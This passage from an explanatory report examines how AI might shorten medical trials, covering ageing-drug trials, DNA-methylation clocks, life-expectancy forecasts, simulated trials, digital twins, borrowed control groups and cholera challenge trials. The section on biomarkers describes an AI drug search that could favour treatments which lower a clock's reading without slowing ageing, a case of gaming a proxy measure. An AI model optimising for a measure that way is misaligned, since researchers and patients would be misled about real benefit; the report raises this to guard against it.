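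Reversing ageing would be much quicker to prove than stopping it. A treatment that immediately made people biologically eight years younger would halve their death rate, and a trial of 10,000 people could detect that in about nine months. This is the best case for Amodei's one-year trials, but it requires the risk of death to fall as soon as treatment starts.

Counting deaths would not show whether the drug had acted on ageing, because a very good heart drug might also prevent a fifth of deaths over five years. But the heart drug's hazard ratio might stay near 0.8, while that of a drug that stopped ageing would keep falling. Researchers would expect such a drug to delay cancer and dementia as well as heart disease.

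### Why nobody could watch lifespan double

If people stopped ageing for good at 66, they would live another 67 years on average, to about 133. Ageing would have to stop at about 63 for the average age at death to reach 150.

Ten years into a trial of such a drug, about 11% of the treated group would have died, compared with 17% of the control group. That would be strong evidence that ageing had stopped for ten years. But the survivors would be only 73, an age most people reach anyway, and a forecast that they would live to 150 would assume that their death rate stays flat for many more decades.

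Amodei concedes this in a footnote, writing that we might have doubled the human lifespan within five to ten years but "may not know it yet". He was less guarded at the World Economic Forum in January 2025, where he said that a doubling in five to ten years was possible "if we really get this AI stuff right", according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* (2025).

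### Trials of rapamycin and metformin

No trial has yet tested whether a drug slows the rise in human death rates with age. The trials so far have been small and have measured other outcomes.

When its results were published, PEARL was the longest trial of rapamycin for healthy ageing. *Influence of rapamycin on safety and healthspan metrics after one year* (Moel, Harinath and colleagues, 2025) reports on 114 people who took 5 or 10 milligrams a week, or a placebo, for 48 weeks. The main outcome, fat around the internal organs, did not change. Women on the higher dose gained muscle and other lean tissue and reported less pain, but there were only eight of them. Side effects were about as common on placebo as on rapamycin.

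PEARL is hard to count as a fair test of rapamycin. Partway through the trial, the researchers learned that their specially prepared capsules delivered only about a third as much of the drug to the blood as the ordinary product. The researchers all worked for AgelessRx, which sells rapamycin to people who want to live longer.

Related drugs have done better on the narrower question of whether they improve immunity in older people. Lamming describes a trial in which people aged 65 or over took everolimus, a close relative of rapamycin, for six weeks and then responded better to a flu vaccine. In a second trial, people who took everolimus, another drug with a similar action, or both also had fewer infections. However, that other drug alone failed to prevent respiratory illness in a company's Phase III trial.

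TAME (Targeting Aging with Metformin), the trial that comes closest to testing ageing itself, hasn't started. It would give the diabetes drug metformin to people aged 65 to 79 and see whether it delays heart disease, cancer and dementia. *The TAME Trial*, from the American Federation for Aging Research, describes a six-year study of more than 3,000 people at 14 institutions. Counting several diseases gives many more events than counting deaths. If 6% of participants had such an event each year, a trial of 3,000 people would need about five and a half years to detect a reduction of a fifth.

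By 2019 the ageing researcher Nir Barzilai had persuaded the FDA to accept the design of the TAME trial of metformin and had raised much of the money, according to *A TAME Attempt to Slow Aging Part 5*. The trial was still only partially funded in 2024, according to Fight Aging!'s *The TAME Trial for Metformin Remains Only Partially Funded*. MedPath's *As billionaires race to fund anti-aging projects, a much-discussed trial goes overlooked* estimates that the trial needs $30 million to $50 million, at most a tenth of the cost of a typical fracture trial. Metformin is an old, cheap drug, so no company would profit if the trial succeeded. If the trial began in January 2027, it would end around 2033.

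Metformin may also be a poor candidate. It did not lengthen the lives of mice in the Interventions Testing Program. Part of the enthusiasm for it came from an observational study in which diabetics on metformin seemed to outlive people without diabetes, but *A TAME Attempt* calls that study flawed. A positive result would be valuable for patients but might not show that the drug slows ageing, since metformin could have prevented heart disease simply by improving blood sugar. TAME's larger contribution might be to show companies and regulators how to run such a trial.

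### Partial reprogramming reaches the clinic

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka found that four genes can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. A body full of such cells would grow tumours. In **partial reprogramming**, researchers switch on some of the genes for a limited time, hoping that old cells will work like young ones again but remain the same type of cell.

Life Biosciences (2026), an American company co-founded by the Harvard geneticist David Sinclair, announced in January that the FDA had cleared the first human trial of the method. The treatment, ER-100, is for two diseases that damage the optic nerve. In June, Ledford (2026) reported in *World-first* that the first participant had received it.

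Doctors inject a harmless virus carrying three of Yamanaka's genes into one eye. The patient then takes doxycycline, a common antibiotic, every day for eight weeks to switch the genes on. The eye is a sensible place to start because doctors can treat it separately and measure vision repeatedly.

Life Biosciences presented its first results in October at a meeting of eye doctors, according to *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026). Three people with glaucoma had received the lowest dose. The company's *First-ever Clinical Study of Epigenetic Restoration* reports that all three tolerated it through day 56 and that two showed early signs of improvement in visual field tests.

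These signs are weak evidence of benefit because test results vary from visit to visit, people get better at such tests with practice, and there was no control group. Day 56 was also the end of the doxycycline course. DeepTech's *“返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, notes that the changes may not last once patients stop taking the drug. The trial will enrol at most 18 people, 12 with glaucoma and six with the other disease.

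FindATrial's *ER-100 treatment for open-angle glaucoma and non-arteritic anterior ischemic optic neuropathy* gives a follow-up of up to five years, and Syfrah, which copies the trial's registry entry, lists March 2032 as the completion date. Later trials could start before then. But it took 20 years from Yamanaka's discovery to the first patient, and ER-100 treats only one part of the eye. A treatment for the whole body would have to reach many cell types without causing cancer in any of them.

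### How ageing clocks work

Because trials that count deaths take so long, most researchers in this field hope to measure ageing from a blood sample. Their main tools are **DNA-methylation clocks**. Methylation is the attachment of small chemical tags to DNA. These tags help control which genes a cell uses, and their pattern changes with age.

To build a clock, researchers take blood from many people and measure the tags at hundreds of thousands of sites. A computer then chooses the sites, and a weight for each, that best predict some target:

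clock reading = b₀ + b₁M₁ + b₂M₂ + … + bₖMₖ

Here *M₁* is the share of DNA copies that carry a tag at the first chosen site, and *b₁* is that site's weight. Most clocks use between 70 and 1,000 sites.

The clocks differ mainly in what they predict. First-generation clocks were trained to predict a person's calendar age. They do this very well, but even a perfect one would only give an age already known from the person's date of birth. Second-generation clocks were trained to predict the risk of death. The table also includes DunedinPACE, which estimates how fast a person is ageing now. *Effect of long-term caloric restriction on DNA methylation measures of biological aging* (Waziry, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers built the three newer measures.

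| Measure | What it learned to predict | Main data |
|---|---|---|
| First-generation clocks | Calendar age | Samples from people of many ages |
| PhenoAge | Risk of death, based on age and nine blood tests | 9,926 people, with up to 23 years of follow-up for deaths, and DNA from about 4,500 others |
| GrimAge | Risk of death, based on eight blood proteins, smoking, age and sex | 2,356 people |
| DunedinPACE | Speed of decline in 19 measures of blood chemistry and organ function | 817 people, examined at ages 26, 32, 38 and 45 |

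A DunedinPACE reading of 1 means one year of biological ageing per calendar year. The test needs only one blood sample, but the data used to develop it took 20 years to collect, according to *DunedinPACE, a DNA methylation biomarker of the pace of aging*.

### One trial, three answers

The best human test of these measures is CALERIE, a trial that assigned 145 healthy adults without obesity to cut their calories by 25% for two years and 75 others to eat as usual. The participants' average age was 38. The dieters actually cut their calories by about 12%.

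Waziry and colleagues found that dieting slowed ageing by 2 to 3% on DunedinPACE and had no clear effect on PhenoAge or GrimAge. *Quantification of the pace of biological aging in humans* reports a much larger effect on an older measure based on ordinary blood tests and similar readings. On that measure, biological age rose by 0.11 years per calendar year in the dieters and 0.71 in the control group, a slowing of about 85%.

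Depending on the measure, the same diet in the same people nearly stopped ageing, slowed it slightly or did nothing. The largest figure is probably the least trustworthy, because it comes from the older measure, which includes things like cholesterol and blood pressure that dieting improves directly. Waziry and colleagues suggest that DunedinPACE may be more sensitive than the other two clocks to a change lasting only two years. But *Does Caloric Restriction Slow the Process of Biological Aging?* (Waziry, 2022), an earlier comparison of six measures, found that some clocks moved slightly the wrong way, though not by more than chance could explain.

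In observational studies, people who age 2 to 3% more slowly, as measured by DunedinPACE, have a risk of death as much as 10 to 15% lower. CALERIE can't show whether its dieters gained that benefit, because a trial needs about 1,600 deaths to prove a 15% reduction, and 220 healthy people in their late thirties might have one death every three years.

PEARL also included a methylation test in 24 participants and found no meaningful change. With so few people, it could have detected only a very large effect.

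### Markers that cannot be gamed

Amodei thinks the most important need may be "reliable, non-Goodhart-able biomarkers of human aging". Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A biological-age clock that predicts death well in ordinary people could stop doing so when researchers, or an AI, search for drugs that lower its reading.

Like other surrogate markers, a clock's reading can change without any change in lifespan, for instance if the tags are only a by-product of ageing. A drug may also change the reading by altering the mix of white blood cells in the sample, since different types carry different tags. Waziry and colleagues checked for this in CALERIE, and their result held. Blood may also look younger while the brain or arteries do not, and no clock measures every harm, such as the loss of some bone density among CALERIE's dieters.

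Reprogramming is the most extreme case of a treatment that can lower clock age without improving health. Yamanaka's genes rewrite the methylation pattern that the clocks measure, so a fully reprogrammed cell has a clock age near zero. But a person whose cells were all fully reprogrammed would die. A lower reading after partial reprogramming is therefore weak evidence of benefit until tests of the organ's function agree with it.

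A larger search makes the problem worse. Suppose an AI screens 1,000 treatments, of which 10 slow ageing and all 10 lower the clock. If 5% of the others also lower it, about 60 treatments will pass, and only one in six of those will slow ageing. Screening a million treatments would produce more passes but the same proportion of false ones. If the AI then picked the treatments with the largest effect on the clock, it might favour those that act on the tags directly.

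Probably no marker of biological age is completely safe from gaming. Researchers could make it harder by using several clocks based on different biology, hiding some of them from the drug's designers, and also testing strength, memory and organ function. AI could help build such a set of tests.

To validate a biological-age clock, researchers would need a set of trials like the one used to validate bone density. Waziry and colleagues say there is no gold standard for biological age, and that showing conclusively whether treating ageing works requires long trials that count disease and deaths. Testing a clock on stored blood from old trials of statins or blood-pressure drugs could provide a quick first check, but those drugs were not designed to slow ageing.

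The first drug that clearly slows ageing would be valuable both as a treatment and as a way to test biological-age clocks. If the drug stopped ageing completely, a five-year trial with regular blood samples could show which clocks had predicted the benefit.

The FDA doesn't recognise ageing as a disease to treat, according to Fight Aging!, and it has not approved a drug based on an ageing clock. *Life Bio's Trial* says the agency sees ageing as inevitable, but raises the possibility that ER-100 is a sign of change. Companies get round this by targeting a recognised disease, as Life Biosciences did with glaucoma. The obstacle is smaller than it sounds, since the FDA accepted TAME's plan to count several diseases together. Formal recognition of ageing might attract investors, but researchers would still have no quick outcome to measure.

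### Demographers and escape velocity

Amodei calls a doubled lifespan "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 years in the twentieth century, and AI could compress the twenty-first century's progress into a decade. He admits that the earlier gains came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood, but argues that smooth trends always combine very different causes, so human scientists would probably have found a way to continue this one.

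In a 2024 paper, the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and three colleagues argued that growth in life expectancy has already slowed. Life expectancy in the longest-lived populations has risen by only about six and a half years since 1990, according to Neuroscience News' *Life Expectancy Growth Slows, Focus Turns to Healthier Aging*. At that pace, it would rise by about 22 years in a century. Olshansky and his colleagues estimate that survival to 100 is unlikely to exceed 15% for women and 5% for men, as quoted by Farrelly (2024) in *Nature Aging Analysis on Radical Life Extension*.

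Gompertz's law, under which adult death rates double with about every eight years of age, explains much of the slowdown. Saving a child adds decades of life, but halving the death rate at every adult age adds only about eight years, because it gives people the death rates of those eight years younger. To add 75 years this way, death rates would have to fall to about 1/660 of their present level. Curing diseases one at a time is therefore very unlikely to double lifespan unless the cures also slow ageing.

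Olshansky's team also calculated that, under radical life extension, 6% of Japanese women would live to 150 and about one in five past 120, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. Olshansky told the magazine he hoped readers would find these scenarios ridiculous.

*Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* conflicts less with Amodei's forecast than its title suggests, because it makes an exception for treatments that markedly slow biological ageing, which he expects. Medical Brief quotes a hopeful passage from the paper about such work bringing a "second longevity revolution". According to a passage quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century*, nobody can yet put a justified number on the effect of future treatments. The paper does weaken the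 argument from past trends, because if ordinary progress would not double lifespan in a century, compressing that progress into ten years would not either.

Other demographers are more hopeful about ordinary progress. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* finds that life expectancy is still rising in leading regions such as northern Italy and Switzerland. It also notes that many experts in the 1960s thought the gains were exhausted, just before deaths from heart disease began to fall, and that people have repeatedly outlived supposed limits.

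The boldest forecasts allow a lifespan of 150 to arrive in stages. The biologist and life-extension advocate Aubrey de Grey set out this idea, which he called "escape velocity", in *Escape Velocity* (2004). He agrees with a critic of life extension that modest success often leads to advances far beyond expectations. The first treatments might give people 20 or 30 more years, during which better ones would appear. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil predicts in Fortune that "the most diligent and informed people" will reach escape velocity by around 2030, when medicine adds more than a year to their remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. FoundMyFitness' *Why AI Could Add Decades to Your Lifespan* presents the immunologist Derya Unutmaz's case that the next ten years may add 50 years to a person's life.

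Under Gompertz's law, escape velocity requires death rates at every age to fall by a little over 8% a year, enough to cancel the 9% rise that comes with each year of age. Amodei writes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. If AI compressed ten years of such progress into one, they would fall by about 18%, and if death rates from all other causes fell as fast, escape velocity would follow easily. But part of the fall in cancer deaths came from people giving up smoking, which better drugs can't speed up, and the trend, built on the easier cancers, may not continue with the harder ones.

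Nobody could confirm in 2030 that Kurzweil was right, because remaining life expectancy would depend on treatments that did not yet exist. Part of his claim could be checked sooner, because the death rate of his most diligent people would stop rising with age if they had reached escape velocity. Following 10,000 of them in their late sixties for about five years should be enough to detect this.

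## Simulated trials, digital twins and borrowed control groups

Trials of slow diseases take years because researchers have to observe people as the disease progresses. A growing number of companies offer to replace some of this observation with computation. They often call their products "virtual trials", a name that covers four methods with different purposes.

| Method | What the computer produces | What still has to come from real participants | If the model is wrong |
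|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic simulation | The effect of a treatment on virtual patients, calculated from equations for how the body works | Nothing, if a regulator accepts the simulation alone | The answer is wrong |
| Outcome prediction | The chance that a planned trial will succeed | Everything, if the company goes ahead | The company runs a bad trial or drops a good drug |
| Digital twins | A forecast of how each participant would fare without the treatment | Nearly everything, from somewhat fewer people | The trial saves less than planned but stays fair |
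| External controls | A control group from medical records or older trials | The results of treated people | The treatment can look better or worse than it is |

### Simulating part of the body

In a **mechanistic simulation**, researchers write equations for the processes that matter in a disease, such as how fast the liver releases sugar, and measure the numbers in those equations in real people. A computer then creates virtual patients, each with slightly different numbers, and calculates what a treatment would do to them.

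The most widely accepted simulator is for type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes almost no insulin. Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padua built it to test software for an "artificial pancreas", which reads a person's blood sugar every few minutes and adjusts an insulin pump. The simulator tracks sugar and insulin through the gut, liver, muscles and blood. Much of its data came from about 200 volunteers without diabetes who ate a meal containing labelled sugar, which researchers could tell apart from sugar made by the liver.

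In 2008 the FDA accepted tests on a simulator's 300 virtual patients in place of animal tests for software that chooses insulin doses. An engineer can give the virtual patients a large dinner, let the software choose the dose and see whether anyone's blood sugar falls dangerously low. Researchers later found that the simulator's predictions matched the blood sugar of 24 real patients well after meals.

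The simulator replaced animal tests but not human trials. Its task was unusually easy because insulin acts within hours, doctors had used it for more than 80 years, and each new test changed only the software. The simulator could not show whether a new diabetes drug damages the liver, because its equations don't include liver damage.

In 2018 FDA scientists published VICTRE, a simulated trial of breast scans with no human participants. They generated 2,986 virtual breasts, put virtual tumours in some, calculated the images two kinds of X-ray machine would produce, and had a program look for the tumours. Three-dimensional scans did better than ordinary mammograms, by a wider margin for solid lumps than for specks of calcium. A real trial with patients and radiologists had found the same pattern, except that three-dimensional scans did, if anything, slightly worse on specks, whereas in the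 simulation they did slightly better.

Scans are easier to simulate than drugs because scanning is mostly physics. Researchers know how to calculate the path of an X-ray through tissue, and the tissue does not react to the picture. A drug trial, however, is run to find out how the body reacts.

### Predicting a trial's result

A program can estimate a planned trial's chance of success without equations for the body. It learns from finished trials how features such as the disease, the drug's target and the results of earlier phases relate to success. OpenAI and the company Babylon trained a language model on findings from 430 trials, according to Fierce Biotech's *With fine-tuned AI models, OpenAI, Babylon aim to predict clinical trial successes*. The model did better than chance even before this training.

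VentureBeat reports that an older program, Insilico's inClinico, scored 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one trial that succeeded and one that failed, a program with this score rates the successful trial higher 88% of the time. However, tests on finished trials are hard to judge, because the program or its designers may already have had some information about the results. The trade publication Drug Discovery News describes most current modelling as retrospective, meaning it helps explain a result after the trial is over.

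BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, has taken a fairer test. It combines prediction with simulation, using DNA data to create virtual patients who match a trial's entry rules and testing a model of the drug on them. In July 2026 it sent its forecasts for several trials to the news agency Reuters before anyone knew the results. By October, five of six forecasts had proved correct (Beasley, 2026, *AI companies run virtual human drug trials*). It had also forecast that Biogen's drug litifilimab would fail in two Phase III trials in systemic lupus, the most common type of lupus. On 3 December Biogen announced that both trials had failed (Campbell, 2026, *Litifilimab Meets Primary End Point in CLE, Misses in SLE*).

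| Drug | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Del-desiran, for a rare muscular dystrophy | Failure | Failure |
| Moderna and Merck's melanoma vaccine | Success | Success |
| Wainua, for heart disease | Weak benefit | Weak benefit |
| Ziltivekimab, for heart disease | Failure | Failure |
| Vaxcyte's pneumococcal vaccine | Success | Success |
| Pelacarsen, for heart disease | Success | Failure |
| Litifilimab, for systemic lupus | Failure | Failure |

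Five correct predictions out of six is weak evidence of skill. Coin flips would get at least five right about 11% of the time (7 of 64 possible sequences). People who follow drug development should do better than chance, because they know, for instance, which drugs did well in Phase II. An analyst who is right 70% of the time would get at least five of six right 42% of the time. Even someone who predicted failure for every drug would have got four right, if Wainua's weak benefit counts as a failure.

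Litifilimab raises the score to six drugs out of seven, which coin tosses would match or beat about 6% of the time. Its two lupus trials had the same design, so they are not independent tests. Failure was also a fairly safe forecast in lupus. Diana Gallagher of Biogen told Reuters that only two biological drugs have won approval for the disease, so an algorithm that relies on past data may lean towards predicting failure. Litifilimab also succeeded in a trial of 455 people with a form of lupus that affects the skin, so a useful forecast has to be about a particular group of patients as well as a drug. It would take about 40 forecasts to show convincingly that a forecaster is right 80% of the time rather than 60%.

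BioinvestGPT's one mistake, about the drug pelacarsen, matters more for AI scenarios than its successes. Pelacarsen lowers lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol in the blood. People born with high levels have more heart attacks, so there was good reason to expect it to help. In September Novartis announced that the drug had not reduced major heart attacks or strokes. Bragi Lovetrue, a co-founder of BioinvestGPT, told Reuters "we got the mechanism wrong", because the model had not accounted for inherited differences in the particle's size. Some AI simulations take a month or less, but the trial that revealed this mistake began in 2019.

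Better forecasts would still save money and spare patients some pointless trials. Suppose 58 of every 100 drugs entering Phase III would succeed, which is close to the average Teslo gives, and a program correctly classifies 80% of good drugs and 80% of bad ones. If companies test only the drugs that pass, they will test about 46 good ones and 8 bad ones, and the success rate will rise to 85%. They will also drop about 12 drugs that work, and nobody will discover the mistake because those drugs won't be tested.

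This is a problem for an argument by Francisco Beca of QuantHealth, another company that simulates trials. He told Reuters that within a few years it will probably be unethical to expose patients to a trial that is likely to fail. That may be right for a drug with a tiny chance of success. But companies would need to run some trials that the program predicts will fail, because otherwise they couldn't measure how often it rejects a good drug.

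### Digital twins in a real trial

A **digital twin** is a forecast of how a trial participant would fare without the treatment. The American company Unlearn uses these forecasts in a method called PROCOVA, in which researchers train a program on control patients from older trials. Before anyone in the new trial receives the drug, the program uses each person's age, test scores and other measurements to predict the result they would have in the control group. The researchers still assign participants to the two groups at random. At the end, they compare the groups as usual but adjust for the forecasts.

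The saving depends on how much of the variation between patients the forecast explains. Suppose each group has *n* people and the outcome has variance σ² (a measure of how widely people's results are spread). The estimated effect of the drug, which is the difference between the groups' averages, then has variance

2σ² ÷ n

If the forecast has a correlation of *r* with the outcome, it explains a share r² of the spread. When researchers subtract the explained part, a share 1 − r² is left, and the variance of the estimated effect falls to

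2σ²(1 − r²) ÷ n

The trial therefore needs only n(1 − r²) people in each group to be as precise as it would have been with *n*. *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment* (2020) derives this reduction in sample size in more detail.

| Correlation between forecast and outcome | Fewer participants needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 81% |

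These figures assume that the trial would otherwise make no adjustment. Many trials already adjust for simple measures such as a patient's first test score. If that alone gives a correlation of 0.4, a twin with a correlation of 0.5 saves only another 11%.

In practice the savings have been at the lower end of the table. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (2026) reports that twins reduced unexplained variance by about 9 to 15% in AWARE, an Alzheimer's trial. *A Weighted Prognostic Covariate Adjustment Method* (2023) reports calculations that twins could have made the control group of another Alzheimer's trial 20% smaller, which would be 10% of all participants in a trial with equal groups. *Enhancing Longitudinal Clinical Trial Efficiency with Digital Twins* (2024) checked such a calculation by randomly removing participants from a finished Alzheimer's trial. With twins, the smaller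 trial still gave a more precise result on a common test of memory and thinking than the standard analysis did.

Fewer participants shorten recruitment but not follow-up. Suppose an Alzheimer's trial recruits 1,000 people over two years and follows each for 18 months, for a total of 42 months. Twins with a correlation of 0.5 would reduce recruitment to 18 months and the whole trial to 36. Even perfect twins could not shorten the follow-up, because they forecast what happens without the drug and researchers still have to see what happens with it.

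Digital twins help much less when a trial counts rare events. *Improving Power in Randomized Controlled Trials with Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2026) extends the method to such trials, and the saving again depends on a correlation. It is very hard to forecast which people will have a stroke. Suppose 2% of participants have a stroke each year, and a program correctly divides them into two halves, one with a 3% risk and the other with a 1% risk. In a one-year trial, this division would explain only about 0.5% of the variation in who has a stroke, so the trial would need only about 0.5% fewer participants. Recruiting only from the high-risk half would reduce the number needed by a third.

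European and American regulators both accept the method in principle. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022) covers Phase II and III trials that measure continuous outcomes, such as test scores. A poor forecast doesn't bias the result, because the program makes it without any data from the new trial and patients are still assigned to groups at random. But a company that overestimates the accuracy of its twins may recruit too few people. Forecasts could become less accurate if, for example, treatment has improved since the older trials. The EMA therefore advises companies to check how well forecasts correlate with actual outcomes in data the program did not learn from, and to keep the trial large enough for its other purposes.

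The FDA declined to review PROCOVA under a programme for new methods, saying that its existing guidance already covered it. In comments reproduced in Fisher's *US FDA comments on Unlearn’s PROCOVA methodology* (2024), the agency added that digital twins may or may not do better than ordinary adjustment, and that it is usually good practice to plan the size of a trial without assuming that twins will reduce it.

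In May 2026, statisticians from European regulators discussed the method with EFSPI (2026), a federation of statisticians in the drug industry. The regulators said they saw few submissions with such combined forecasts and found the forecasts hard to interpret. They also expressed some doubt that trials should shrink at all, because a trial needs enough people to study safety and differences between groups of patients. EFSPI questioned why a forecast has to be interpretable if its only purpose is to make the result more precise.

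The rule of three supports the regulators' concern about safety, but a company could use twins without shrinking the trial. With a correlation of 0.5, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect would instead have about a 90% chance. Half as many good drugs would then fail by chance, which might save more time than slightly faster recruitment.

A more radical proposal is to replace the people in the control group with digital twins. Any error in the forecasts would then become an error in the drug's apparent effect. The FDA's cancer office is willing to consider the proposal but is not ready to endorse it, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA ‘Thinking Deeply’ On ‘Digital Twins’ As Placebo Control*. In 2026 the FDA also asked for comments on a pilot programme for AI in early trials. Companies and academics asked the agency to clarify the pilot's aims, RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI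 pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports.

### Control groups from medical records

Researchers can also give the drug to everyone in a trial and draw an **external control group** from medical records, patient registries or older trials. They apply the trial's entry rules to the records and choose patients who resemble the treated ones in age, severity of illness and other characteristics. They start follow-up at an equivalent point for both groups and compare the outcomes.

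Borrowed control groups work best for severe diseases with a predictable course. In 2017 the FDA approved cerliponase alfa for a rare inherited brain disease in which children gradually lose the ability to walk and speak. The evidence came from comparing 22 treated children with 42 untreated children whose decline doctors had already recorded. Untreated children rarely stop getting worse, so the comparison was convincing without a placebo group.

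For common diseases, people who take a treatment often differ from those who don't in ways that aren't recorded. Observational studies once suggested that hormone therapy after the menopause cut the risk of heart disease by a third or more. A large randomised trial published in 2002 found no protection and slightly more heart attacks. The results differed partly because women who took hormones in the observational studies tended to be healthier and richer to begin with.

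The best check on this kind of evidence is RCT-DUPLICATE, an FDA-funded project that used American insurance records to imitate 32 randomised trials and published the comparison in 2023. For each trial, the researchers applied its entry rules to the records, found patients who had started one of the two treatments, matched the two groups on many characteristics and counted the same outcomes as the trial. The results from the records correlated with the trial results at 0.82. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the records could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16. The researchers made this division after seeing the results, so the 0.93 may overstate the agreement.

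RCT-DUPLICATE relied on records of patients on both treatments, which existed because doctors were already prescribing the drugs. There are no such records for a new cure. Researchers can take the control group from existing records, which may halve the number of people they need to recruit, but they still have to follow the treated group. If a drug takes five years to prevent dementia, that follow-up takes five years, even if the control group's records already cover the same length of time.

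Records also have practical faults. Drug Discovery News lists missing entries, inconsistent coding and irregular follow-up, and says randomised trials remain the standard. AI could help clean up the records, but it cannot recover measurements that no one took.

Some trials borrow only part of a control group. Bayesian statistics combines new results with earlier information, so researchers might treat 200 control patients from past trials as worth 50 new ones and recruit 50 fewer. Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials* describes draft guidance from January 2026 that allows such methods in the main analysis of a drug trial. Companies must justify using the earlier data and show that it won't bias the result. If ordinary care has improved since the earlier patients were treated, a new drug could look more effective than it is.

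### Whether simulation could replace trials

Ray Kurzweil expects simulation to go much further. In a June 2024 article for *The Economist*, quoted by Econlib, he describes AI simulating groups of proteins, then cells, tissues, organs and eventually the whole body. He writes that this "will ultimately replace today's clinical trials", but gives no date in that passage. He also makes the fair criticism that trials measure averages, and that perhaps no participant matches a given patient in genes, other illnesses and other medicines.

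Econlib replies that none of this will happen unless the FDA gives up much of its power. But pelacarsen suggests a more basic obstacle. BioinvestGPT failed to simulate the drug correctly because its model left out something that mattered, not because a regulator prevented it from doing so.

In 2012 a team at Stanford University simulated a very simple bacterium, including all 525 of its genes. Simulating one cell division took about ten hours, roughly as long as the real bacterium takes to divide. A human cell has about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, and many of the numbers needed to simulate one are unknown.

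Most newer **virtual cells** are programs trained on experimental data rather than built from detailed equations. Researchers switch off genes or add drugs in large numbers of cells and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. They use the results to train a program to predict the changes for combinations, or kinds of cell, that it has not seen. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared several leading models with very simple rules, such as adding the separate effects of two genes, and found that none of the models did better. In the same year the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, reported that its model State beat simple rules on several large sets of data. State was trained on more than 100 million treated cells, so a shortage of data may have been part of the earlier problem, and laboratory robots and more funding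 can fix that shortage.

A good virtual cell would save laboratories weeks of work and might help them choose better targets, which could reduce failures in Phase II. But most of the data comes from cells in a dish, often cancer cells, measured soon after treatment. Even perfect predictions of those measurements would not show whether a drug raises blood pressure or causes cancer ten years later.

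A whole-body model would need data from living organs, many of which doctors cannot safely sample. KJ Muldoon's doctors, for example, decided against taking a piece of his liver. The model would also need data on how people differ and on what happens when someone changes a process in the body, because researchers who only watch untreated people can mistake a by-product for a cause, as happened with HDL. The diabetes simulator needed data from about 200 volunteers to describe what happens to sugar in the hours after a meal. A model of ageing would need similar detail over decades. Long-running studies with stored blood could supply some of it, but researchers would still have to follow people for ten years to record ten years of change in their arteries.

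An incomplete model could still be useful. For a new statin, dozens of past trials could provide data to train the model and test its predictions. A regulator might then reasonably accept a simulation in place of a large trial, as it might for a near copy of an existing biological medicine.

The effects of a drug with a new mechanism are harder to predict because there are no past trials of similar drugs. A quick way to test a model on this problem would be to withhold a whole class of older drugs, such as those that raise HDL, from its training data and have it predict their effects. The test would be informative only if the designers removed every trace of the results, including later theories developed to explain them. The model could also predict a new drug's effects on blood pressure or blood proteins before the first human dose. Researchers could check those predictions within weeks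 and so identify a failing model early.

Even if the model passed those checks, researchers could learn whether it can predict strokes or deaths only by running outcome trials. If it correctly predicted the results for all of ten drugs with new mechanisms, it could still be wrong on one in four drugs of that kind. The ten trials could run at the same time, but for heart disease or dementia they would probably take several years, as pelacarsen's did.

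## Trials that infect volunteers on purpose

For some infectious diseases, researchers can get real outcomes much sooner than in an ordinary trial. In a **human challenge trial**, they give healthy volunteers either a vaccine or a placebo, deliberately expose all of them to the infection, and treat those who fall ill. A trial of a few dozen people can produce results within weeks of exposure.

### Why exposing everyone saves time

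In an ordinary vaccine trial, called a field trial, participants go about their lives while researchers wait for some of them to catch the disease. Most never come into contact with it, so they reveal little about the vaccine. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

*p₁* is the share of the placebo group who catch the infection and *p₂* is the share of the vaccine group who do. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, (z₁ + z₂)² is about 7.85. If a vaccine prevents half of infections and 1% of the placebo group catch the infection, *p₁* is 0.01, *p₂* is 0.005 and each group needs about 4,700 people. If 60% of the placebo group catch it, each group needs about 40 people to test the same vaccine.

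| Share of infections the vaccine prevents | Total participants if 1% of the placebo group catch it | Total participants if 60% catch it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 9,300 | About 80 |
| 80% | About 2,900 | About 24 |

The field trial may also need a year or more for 1% of the placebo group to catch the disease.

The saving in participants grows when a trial compares many vaccines. Ten vaccines that each prevent half of infections could share one placebo group, so a challenge trial would need about 440 people and a field trial about 51,000. This saving would be useful if AI designed vaccines faster than field trials could test them.

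### Cholera

In June 2016 the FDA approved Vaxchora, a cholera vaccine for travellers. It was the first time the agency had based an approval on a challenge trial, according to the University of Maryland School of Medicine's *FDA Approves Vaccine for Cholera Invented and Developed at University of Maryland* (2016). A field trial was impractical because so few travellers catch cholera.

The trial's results appear in Chen, Cohen and colleagues (2016), *Single-dose Live Oral Cholera Vaccine CVD 103-HgR Protects Against Human Experimental Infection*. The researchers gave 95 volunteers the vaccine and 102 a placebo, then exposed 134 of them to cholera either ten days or three months later. They counted the volunteers who lost at least three litres of fluid, which can be fatal without treatment. The volunteers stayed on a hospital ward, where staff replaced the fluid.

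| Group | Moderate or severe cholera | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 39 of 66 (59%) | |
| Vaccine ten days earlier | 2 of 35 (6%) | 90% |
| Vaccine three months earlier | 4 of 33 (12%) | 80% |

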